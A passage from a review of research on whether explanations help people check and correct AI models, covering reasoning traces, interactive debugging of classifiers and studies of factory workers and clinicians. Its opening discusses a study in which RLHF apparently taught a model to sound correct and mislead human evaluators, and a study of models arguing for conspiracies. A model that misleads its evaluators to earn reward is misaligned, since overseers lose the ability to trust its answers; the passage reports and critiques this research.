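It is doubtful whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training process cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model didn't see the stories at all. Under those conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can earn more reward only by sounding correct. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, the resulting model chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

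The critics supplied the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who say that cutting off long inputs is common and that real supervisors often have no time to read the source either. The critics accept that the general risk is real. They also found cut-off inputs in about a third of the programming problems, but would be somewhat surprised if those explained most of the effect in programming.

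The criticism concerns how the model came to write better arguments, and it doesn't undermine the measurements of people. Evaluators approved many more wrong answers once the arguments improved, even though they had the story in front of them and were paid more for a correct judgement.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer, which gives people much more text to check. This working can help the model reach an answer without being easy for people to use. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated the raw working of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as less interpretable and more mentally demanding than summaries of that working, explanations written afterwards, or working that a program had generated to be correct.

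In an experiment in *ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025), people understood a model's reasoning more accurately, and with less effort, from interactive diagrams than from the raw text. But someone can follow an argument perfectly and still accept a false step, so understanding the reasoning better doesn't necessarily mean finding its mistakes.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning to test whether people would notice them. People had the most trouble noticing missing steps, perhaps because they assumed the steps were too obvious to mention. Those who missed an error often kept trusting the model. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared ways of presenting reasoning to 50 participants, and found that people's preferences, their success at verifying answers and how well their trust matched the model's reliability did not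 correspond.

These experiments mostly compare one kind of reasoning text with another, so they are poor evidence on whether people catch more errors when they see the reasoning than when they see only the answer. People who find an error in the reasoning still can't be sure the answer is wrong. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes tests in which models trained on correct reasoning often gave the right answer after incorrect reasoning.

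The main experiments on checking answers used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two very small models, all far weaker than the best models of 2026. Si and colleagues' participants most often caught a wrong explanation by noticing a contradiction. A stronger model probably contradicts itself less, which could make its mistakes harder to catch.

There is little sign that true arguments are reliably more persuasive than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with one of several leading models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. On average, the models could move people's beliefs substantially in either direction, and people found them more informative when they argued for the conspiracy. Later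 corrections reversed the effect. The participants were having a conversation rather than checking an answer. The researchers had also allowed the models to lie, so the result shows what models can do more than what they normally do.

As models improve, hearing opposing arguments may help judges more than hearing one side. When Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Making a lone consultant more persuasive made judges less accurate. However, the judges in those tests were language models, and the debaters could quote from a short story that contained everything they needed.

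## Experiments on finding and correcting model errors

Catching a wrong answer avoids one mistake, but the model will probably make the same mistake again. If an explanation shows what went wrong, people may be able to correct the model itself and improve its later answers. Researchers test this by letting people change a model and measuring how accurate it is afterwards. They also plant a fault in a model and ask people whether they would be willing to use the model. Nearly all of these experiments involve small classifiers of text or images.

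### How a correction reaches the model

To correct a model this way, a person looks at a prediction and the reasons given for it, and marks a reason that is wrong. The system uses that mark to change the model or its training data, and retrains the model. The person then looks at the new predictions and repeats the process.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built a program of this kind called EluciDebug. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, one for hockey and one for baseball. Its classifier estimates how likely each word is to occur in each folder:

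$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_{x} (p_{xc} + F_{xc})}$$

Here $F_{wc}$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the training messages for folder $c$, and $p_{wc}$ is a small number, usually 1, that stops the estimate from being zero. The sum covers all the words the classifier uses.

In an invented example, the word "Tuesday" happens to appear five times in the hockey messages and never in the baseball messages. The classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in each folder. The probability of "Tuesday" is then 6/50 for hockey and 1/50 for baseball, so each "Tuesday" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by six.

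EluciDebug would show "Tuesday" in large letters in hockey's colour. A user who saw that the day of the week is irrelevant could delete the word, and the classifier would stop using it. The user could also drag a bar to make the word less important, which would change $p_{wc}$. Without this kind of feedback, the user would have to find baseball messages that mention Tuesday and label them one by one until the word's counts in the two sports were about equal.

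When a person marks a feature as irrelevant, CAIPI (Teso and Kersting, 2019) creates extra training examples that are identical to the original except for that feature, so that the model learns to ignore it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) instead constrained the model's explanations during training to discourage it from relying on features that people had ruled out.

Deleting a word is less useful in a neural network, which combines words into features of its own. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, had people switch off those features instead. Their networks reduced each text to 30 features, $\mathbf{f}$, and calculated the probability of each category as

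$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}\bigl((\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q})\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ holds the weights, $\mathbf{b}$ holds constants and softmax turns scores into probabilities. $\mathbf{Q}$ is a grid of ones that multiplies $\mathbf{W}$ entry by entry. For each feature, people saw a cloud of the phrases that activated it most and chose the category it fitted. If most of them disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers set that feature's column of $\mathbf{Q}$ to zero and retrained the final layer.

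### Early successes

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. The classifier started with five messages in each folder, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages.

The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A classifier scores high only if it finds most of the messages that belong in a folder and puts few others there. The last row shows the scores of classifiers that the researchers later retrained on the same labels, using every word in the messages.

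| | Labels only | Explanations and word feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the words used in the session | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |

People with explanations built a better classifier from about a quarter as many labels, which is useful when someone has only a few messages to learn from. The labels-only group was at a disadvantage during the session, however, because its classifier always used just ten words chosen by the program. The group with explanations added 34.5 words and removed 8.2 on average, finishing with about 36. Kulesza and colleagues had checked beforehand that 50 automatically chosen words worked no better than 10. But once the classifiers could use every word, the labels-only group did better.

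People who had used the full program also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds, because only they could see a list of the classifier's important words during the test.

Ribeiro and colleagues reported another early success in their 2016 paper on LIME. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations of the classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and deleted words they thought were irrelevant. After three rounds of deleting and retraining, the classifiers were more accurate on a separate collection of web pages about religion. No comparison group deleted words without seeing explanations, so it isn't clear how much LIME contributed.

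Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used the same two collections to test FIND. Ten online workers judged each word cloud, and the researchers used their votes to switch off about 14 of the network's 30 features. F1 fell slightly on the newsgroup posts, from 0.853 to 0.828, but rose on the web pages, from 0.731 to 0.799. This would be expected if the network had been relying on frequent posters' names, which are no use outside the newsgroups. A good correction can therefore lower a model's score on the data its developers normally test it on.

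FIND's results on gender bias were mixed. One network classified people as surgeons or nurses from their biographies, and often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. After workers switched off about 11 features, a measure of the gender difference in false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. But on a network that detected abusive posts, the workers' choices increased gender bias. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept these features because they were relevant to abuse. One person then switched off every feature that involved gender, 18 of the 30, which mostly reduced the bias but lowered F1 by 4% on that dataset.

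Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared the corrected networks only with the originals, so their results can't show that people need word clouds to make good corrections. A preliminary experiment does show that people's judgements contained useful information. Switching off the ten features that participants rated highest hurt performance much more than switching off the ten they rated lowest.

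The method would take a lot of work for a larger model. BERT has 768 features before its final layer, so asking ten people about each feature's word cloud would require 7,680 answers.

### Is it the explanation or the feedback?

EluciDebug gave people explanations and a new way to respond at the same time. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied the two separately, again with emails about hockey and baseball. Some participants saw the three words that most influenced each prediction, and others saw no explanation. Within each group, some gave no feedback, some corrected or confirmed the prediction, and some named three words the model should use. Each participant reviewed 20 emails. In one experiment, 180 people saw a model that was right about 76% of the time. Another 180 people saw a model that was right about 94% of the time.

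The researchers applied the feedback after the sessions were over. For the weak model, people's labels raised accuracy by 7.1 percentage points and their suggested words raised it by 9.7. Seeing explanations made a difference of less than 0.2 points. The stronger model improved by only about one point, and explanations again made almost no difference.

This suggests that much of EluciDebug's success came from letting people name words rather than from the explanations. However, people hardly needed explanations for this task. They could tell the two sports apart in 91% of the emails and could easily think of words like "goalie" themselves. Explanations might matter more when a model relies on something that wouldn't occur to anyone, such as the name of a frequent poster.

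With the weak model, explanations also made people more frustrated and less willing to use it, while being able to give feedback had the opposite effect. Smith-Renner and colleagues therefore recommend not giving explanations unless people can also give feedback. But their data don't show that explanations were frustrating because people couldn't give feedback, since explanations increased frustration by a similar amount whether or not they could. Participants mostly complained that the model wasn't good enough.

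That complaint was fair, because the model had got 5 of the 20 messages wrong and participants were imagining using it to sort their boss's email. Explanations that make people reluctant to rely on a poor model are arguably working as they should, even though satisfaction falls. With the stronger model, explanations had no significant effect on frustration.

Many people also expected the weak model to correct itself. Of those who had given no feedback, 53% thought it would correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong. One participant in the second experiment wrote that "the machine gains consciousness". People who expect a model to correct itself may see little reason to report errors.

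### Explanations for people who label data

In active learning, a person labels the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, and the model learns from those labels. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) tested whether showing that person the model's reasons helps. Its 36 participants labelled census records by whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year (the original threshold of $50,000, adjusted for inflation). Twelve saw only the record, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw both and a bar chart of the five most important features.

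Everyone labelled 20 records for a model that had just started learning and 20 for one that had already learned from about 200 labels.

| | Record only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, early model | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct labels, later model | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Gain in early model's accuracy (points) | 13.7 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
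| Gain in later model's accuracy (points) | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

On average, the models improved by about the same amount in all three conditions, but explanations seem to have had opposite effects on different people. Compared with seeing only the prediction, explanations helped people who had done well on practice records give better labels, but led people who had done badly to give worse ones (p = .03 for the interaction). The people who had done badly accepted more of the model's wrong predictions. This is a particular risk in active learning, where people label the cases on which the model's predictions are least reliable. However, each condition had only twelve people, so a few unusual participants could have produced the pattern.

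Explanations had some benefits. People who saw them were more cautious than others about deploying the early model and became more trusting of the later, better one. They also rated the model's reasons higher when its prediction was right than when it was wrong. A system might be able to learn from those ratings as well as from the labels, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Faults that people already suspect

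All of this assumes that people can recognise a bad reason for a prediction. The best-known evidence that they can is another experiment from Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 paper. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME showed which parts of each picture had influenced the prediction, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

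The students had already seen the same predictions once, and no group looked at them twice without explanations. Still, a rise from 12 to 25 is probably too large to come from a second look alone.

Explanations have also helped people find a planted fault in tabular data. Kaur and colleagues' study of data scientists had no comparison group without explanations, so *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) ran a new experiment with online workers on one of the bugs from that study, which involved missing values. People did better with SHAP, or with a type of model that shows a separate curve for each feature, than with the predictions alone. LIME didn't give the same advantage.

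These faults are easy to find in one important respect. The researchers chose the cue and made sure that it appeared in what participants saw. Outside an experiment, an explanation can only point to a cue that is present in the cases someone happens to inspect. If the cue occurs in a fraction $r$ of cases and a person looks at $n$ of them at random, the chance of meeting it at least once is

$$1 - (1-r)^n$$

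If a cue appears in 2% of cases, someone who inspects 20 explanations has only a 33% chance of seeing it, and they would still have to realise that it matters.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem directly. They added a cue to all the training images of one category, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of children's hands. To check that a model $f$ had really learned to rely on the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other categories and measured how often the model switched to category $j$, the one with the tag:

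$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with tag}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 on every cue.

Heatmaps of tagged X-rays highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. Their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But the heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the model didn't rely on it, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61. So someone who sees a highlighted tag could easily conclude that the model relies on it when it doesn't. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, the heatmaps were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for.

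Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned only some participants about possible irrelevant cues. The table shows median ratings on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). TCAV scores how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named, such as stripes.

| Explanation | No warning: normal model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: normal model | Warning: faulty model |
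|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rated the faulty model unfavorably. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had no warning, which is a little too harsh. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the normal model a 4, while people who saw no explanation gave both models a 4. The explanations apparently raised some doubt, but a middling rating probably wouldn't stop anyone from deploying the model.

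Even when people do suspect a fault, explanations may add little. Anyone who suspects that the model relies on the tag can add it to some X-rays and see whether the predictions change, which is how the researchers confirmed the fault. This test doesn't require an explanation of the model, and it avoids the false alarms that heatmaps give. Explanations would be most valuable for suggesting what to test, but the evidence for them is weakest for that use.

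*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some kinds of explanation may be effective at revealing an unknown cue. It proposes a way to score any kind of explanation on how well it can do this. But as with simulated participants, a good score wouldn't show that people notice the cue.

People can also neglect explanations in favour of simpler evidence. In an earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants acted as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. They viewed images of dogs from four breeds at a time, along with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether each model was fit to sell. They struggled to identify defective models from the heatmaps and mostly relied on whether the predictions were right. This strategy is reasonable, but it fails when a model gets the right answer for a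 bad reason. Similarly, in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the model's price formula did not help people notice that it had overpriced a flat.

### Choosing between two models

Developers often have to choose between models. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an early version of this task, also by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which people saw explanations of two models with similar test scores and had to pick the one without a bug.

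Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, gave a similar choice to people with experience of machine learning. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on pictures of cars, vans and trucks to simulate a mistake. Participants studied 32 example images with both models' predictions and confidence. They then answered 15 questions, most of which asked which model was more likely to be right about a new image.

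Some participants saw heatmaps only on the examples, and others also saw them on the new images. The researchers tested two real methods and an "oracle", an artificial heatmap designed so that the difference between the two models' maps always revealed the answer. Participants who saw no heatmaps were right 67.8% of the time.

| | Heatmaps on examples only | Heatmaps on examples and new images |
|---|---|---|
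| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

None of these results differed significantly from 67.8% after a correction for multiple comparisons. The study had only 43 people divided among seven groups, so it could have missed a gain of ten points or more. The published margins of error, about ten points each way, are probably too narrow, because they seem to treat all of a group's answers as independent.

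The oracle heatmaps contained the answer to every question about a new image, yet people who could see them answered about a quarter of the questions wrong. Nobody had told them the rule behind the heatmaps, and they interpreted the maps in many different ways. One participant decided that a model preferred things with smooth lines. Real heatmaps are less informative and follow no such simple rule, so people are likely to find them at least as hard to interpret.

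SmoothGrad's low score with heatmaps on the new images came close to significance (p = .010, against a threshold of .0083). Participants' comments suggest that a heatmap may lower scores by distracting people from more useful evidence, such as which model had been right about similar pictures. Of those who saw heatmaps only on the examples, 39% said they had looked for similar examples to guide their answers, compared with about 6% of those who also had heatmaps on the new images. Some in the second group described simply reading each map.

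Im and colleagues also report that explanations helped people describe the models more accurately. Five of the 12 people with oracle heatmaps mentioned that one model tended to mistake cars for buses or trains, compared with one of the six who had no heatmaps. The opposite happened in a second task, where participants had to predict whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's output. If the model had detected no bus or train in the original picture, blurring made no difference. Five of the six people without heatmaps noticed this pattern, but only about three of the 24 with real heatmaps did. One person who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps thought instead that the model was responding to streaks of similar colour.

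## Studies of professionals and of systems in use

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers doing an unfamiliar task. Professionals might benefit more from explanations, because they know enough about the subject to judge whether a reason is good. Several research teams have tested this with factory workers and doctors, with mixed results.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

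*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that explanations help professionals. In one experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one. All participants saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image, and the researchers told them that a score below 90 meant the AI suspected a defect or lesion. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

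Someone who approved every item would be right 86% of the time, because most items had no fault. The researchers therefore measured balanced accuracy, which would give that person only 50%:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faulty items rejected}}{\text{all faulty items}} + \frac{\text{good items approved}}{\text{all good items}}\right)$$

| | Workers: score | Workers: score and heatmap | Radiologists: score | Radiologists: score and heatmap |
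|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Faults or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points for the workers (p = .001) and 4.7 points for the radiologists (p = .01), and neither group took longer to decide. With heatmaps, both groups did slightly better on average than the AI alone, which scored 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays.

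Senoner and colleagues argue that heatmaps help because experts can compare the AI's prediction with what they know, then follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The factory workers did more of both, which fits this explanation. The radiologists followed more of the right predictions but overruled fewer of the wrong ones, and they did not find more lesions. Their whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms, on about 23% of the healthy X-rays instead of 32%, judging by the published figures. That is still useful, since a false alarm can send a healthy patient for a CT scan.

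The last row of the table is based on very few AI errors. The AI's published scores imply that it was wrong on only 5 of the 200 circuit boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays. By the same arithmetic, workers without heatmaps accepted 15 of 110 wrong predictions and workers with heatmaps accepted 4 of 130, but all of those decisions concerned the same five boards, so five different errors could have given a different result.

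The factory result probably depends a good deal on workers being able to see the fault where the heatmap marks it. The heatmaps highlighted differences from a faultless board, and the workers had a photograph of one for comparison. If the heatmap marks an empty space where that photograph shows a component, the worker can see that the board is defective, much as someone can check whether a highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall. Expertise seems to matter less, since heatmaps still improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points when Senoner and colleagues repeated the inspection task with online workers who had no experience of it.

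A mark on an X-ray is harder to check, because the radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow is a lesion. In many other jobs, such as lending, there is no object or image to inspect. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only visual inspection and one kind of explanation.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of heatmaps because the researchers never told participants how accurate the AI was. Factory workers who saw only the score did 7 points worse than they would have by following it, which suggests that they didn't know how good it was. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, a statement of the model's accuracy helped people about as much as a heatmap did. The Siemens study didn't test whether such a statement would have helped there too.

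### Doctors given a biased model

A heatmap could also warn a doctor that the AI has a bad reason for its diagnosis, by marking a place with no sign of disease. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants were given the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

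Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated anyone aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age. About half of the clinicians saw heatmaps with all six predictions.

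Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the predictions moved them from that baseline, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the standard model, even though clinicians had plenty of other information about the patient. Heatmaps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. Given the interval, the explanations could have undone more than half of it or made it somewhat worse, but they didn't solve the problem.

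These figures also give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a fraction $b$ of predictions are biased in this way, the AI stops being useful on average when

$$2.9(1-b) = 11.3\,b$$

which gives $b \approx 0.20$, or one prediction in five. With heatmaps the same calculation gives about one in three. (This treats the small differences between the columns as real, and assumes that clinicians would react in the same way whatever the share of biased predictions.)

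One possible reason the heatmaps didn't warn people is that a doctor who sees a bright patch over a bone may not realise that it should count against the diagnosis. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Doctors also have some reason to ignore such a patch, because heatmaps can highlight irrelevant things even when a model is working normally, as Adebayo and colleagues found with tags on X-rays of hands.

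Jabbour and colleagues' experiment matters beyond one hospital task because regulators have recommended explanations as a safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make its logic clear enough for clinicians to review. The experiment is a fairly direct test of that idea, and a better one than most because it included wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants received only correct advice, so they could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

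### Choosing a treatment

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and made two-thirds of them right.

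They also compared three kinds of explanation. The first listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the prediction. The second gave relevant rules for prescribing, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The third was a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. They included it to test whether the mere presence of an explanation has an effect.

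| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without an AI recommendation and 0.356 on average with one, so the AI made no overall difference. Wrong recommendations lowered their scores, and correct ones didn't significantly raise them.

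Jacobs and colleagues emphasise that clinicians did significantly worse than their baseline when a wrong recommendation came with facts from the patient's history (0.262 against 0.357). But most of that fall may be due to the recommendation itself, because a wrong recommendation with no explanation lowered the score to 0.298, and the intervals around 0.262 and 0.298 overlap heavily. The placebo results give no sign that clinicians followed a recommendation just because it came with an explanation.

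Explanations had little chance to help in this study, because clinicians rarely followed the AI's recommendations. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose a treatment in line with the recommendation 34% of the time, and those who called themselves extremely familiar with it did so only 5% of the time. Clinicians more familiar with machine learning were also more confident in their choices and less accurate. Yet they rated the recommendations as more helpful (a correlation of 0.32), so their ratings would have given a very misleading picture of how they used the AI.

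The low scores also make it unclear whether the answers counted as correct were right. A group of experienced psychiatrists who scored 0.357 out of 1 may have chosen badly, or they may have disagreed with the five experts. Nobody can tell which without knowing how the patients would have responded to each drug. Senoner and colleagues didn't have this problem because their circuit boards either had a defect or didn't.

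*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar panel of five experts, and the doctors it studied disagreed with one another even more visibly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it partly by adjusting fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Across six complicated cases, the doctors working without AI collectively chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case.

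Sivaraman and colleagues varied the form of the AI's advice rather than testing explanations, but their results show something that most experiments on explanations can't measure. Their 228 critical care physicians saw either one recommended treatment, two or three to consider, or up to three to avoid. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have managed only 31.8% by always following it. (Doctors without AI scored 47.1%, which was not significantly lower.)

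When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to it, such as one with slightly more fluid. These choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. Some doctors would have picked the same treatments without AI, and the evidence that poor advice increased such choices is weak (p = .09). Still, an experiment in which people can only accept or reject an answer could not measure these adjustments, so it would miss any help an explanation might give doctors in seeing which part of a recommendation to change.

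In records of 6,928 past patients, following the AI's recommendations was associated with better estimated outcomes than following the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complicated case. These may be the cases where doctors most want help.

### Confidence and trust among dermatologists

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) is the clinical experiment that best separates accuracy from confidence and trust. In it, 116 clinicians decided whether magnified photographs of skin showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They worked first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and an explanation.

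The researchers designed the explanations to resemble a dermatologist's. They had 14 specialists annotate 3,611 photographs with established signs, such as white lines, or black dots at the edge of a mole, and trained the AI to detect them. Each explanation named and outlined the signs that the AI had detected. This partly solves a problem that Colin and colleagues identified with ordinary heatmaps, which show which parts of an image influenced a model but not what it detected there.

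| | No AI | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI | n/a | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnoses clearly improved clinicians' accuracy, and adding explanations raised it by less than a point more (p = .34). But the explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's diagnoses by about 18%, and both increases were highly significant. With explanations, clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often overall (p = .009). Their increase in agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points.

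Clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with the ones they had given, although the correlation was only 0.09. With explanations, they trusted the AI more, but gave its confident and uncertain diagnoses nearly the same average trust scores, 6.95 and 6.96.

Explanations don't always have this effect on professionals. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, no explanation significantly changed clinicians' confidence or how helpful they found the recommendations. The explanations shown to the dermatologists were much more detailed and used terms from their own training, which may be why they were more reassuring. The dermatologists also always saw explanations last, so some of their extra confidence could have come from looking at the case again.

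*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 photographs while the researchers tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnoses alone and 82.7% with explanations as well (p = .013). The researchers suggest the result may have been better than in the earlier study because participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, the AI was more accurate, and the explanations gave only the sign the AI was most sure of instead of everything it had detected.

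Those changes may have helped, but the two studies don't really conflict, because a true gain of one or two points would fit both. The published p-values suggest a confidence interval of about −1 to +3 points for the earlier effect and about +0.5 to +5 points for the later one.

It is also uncertain whether the later gain came from the explanations, because, as in Hase and Bansal's tests, everyone did the same items without explanations first, and no group did them twice without explanations. The researchers reply that doctors are bad at recognising medical images they have seen before. But practice could help even someone who doesn't remember the photographs, and the gain amounts to less than half a photograph per person.

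The eye tracking shows that dermatologists put more effort into cases where they disagreed with the AI. Without explanations, their eyes came to rest about 14 times on photographs where they agreed with it and 20 times where they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 17 and 23. The dermatologists evidently didn't skip the explanations to save time, but eye movements can't show whether they were checking the AI's reasons or struggling to understand them.

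Other work on medical images also suggests that explanations add little once a doctor has the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and the one it calls the most rigorous of these had no clinicians as participants.

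### Who uses explanations inside organisations

In all of these experiments, the person making the decision saw the explanations. In practice, organisations may use explanations for other purposes. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and about thirty worked at organisations that had tried them or advised companies on them.

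Engineers and data scientists were by far the most common users of explanations. They used them to debug a model or check it before release, for example by asking whether its most important features made sense. Feature attribution was the most popular method. Nobody reported using explanations of a whole model in a deployed system, although some had studied them in research.

Data scientists who didn't yet use explanations mostly wanted help with similar work. One hoped to find out whether a model with 60 features would do as well with 5. Others wanted to know which features mattered when the incoming data changed, or to pass the internal audits that financial regulators require. But some wanted explanations for outsiders. One company needed to give customers reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed to answer complaints.

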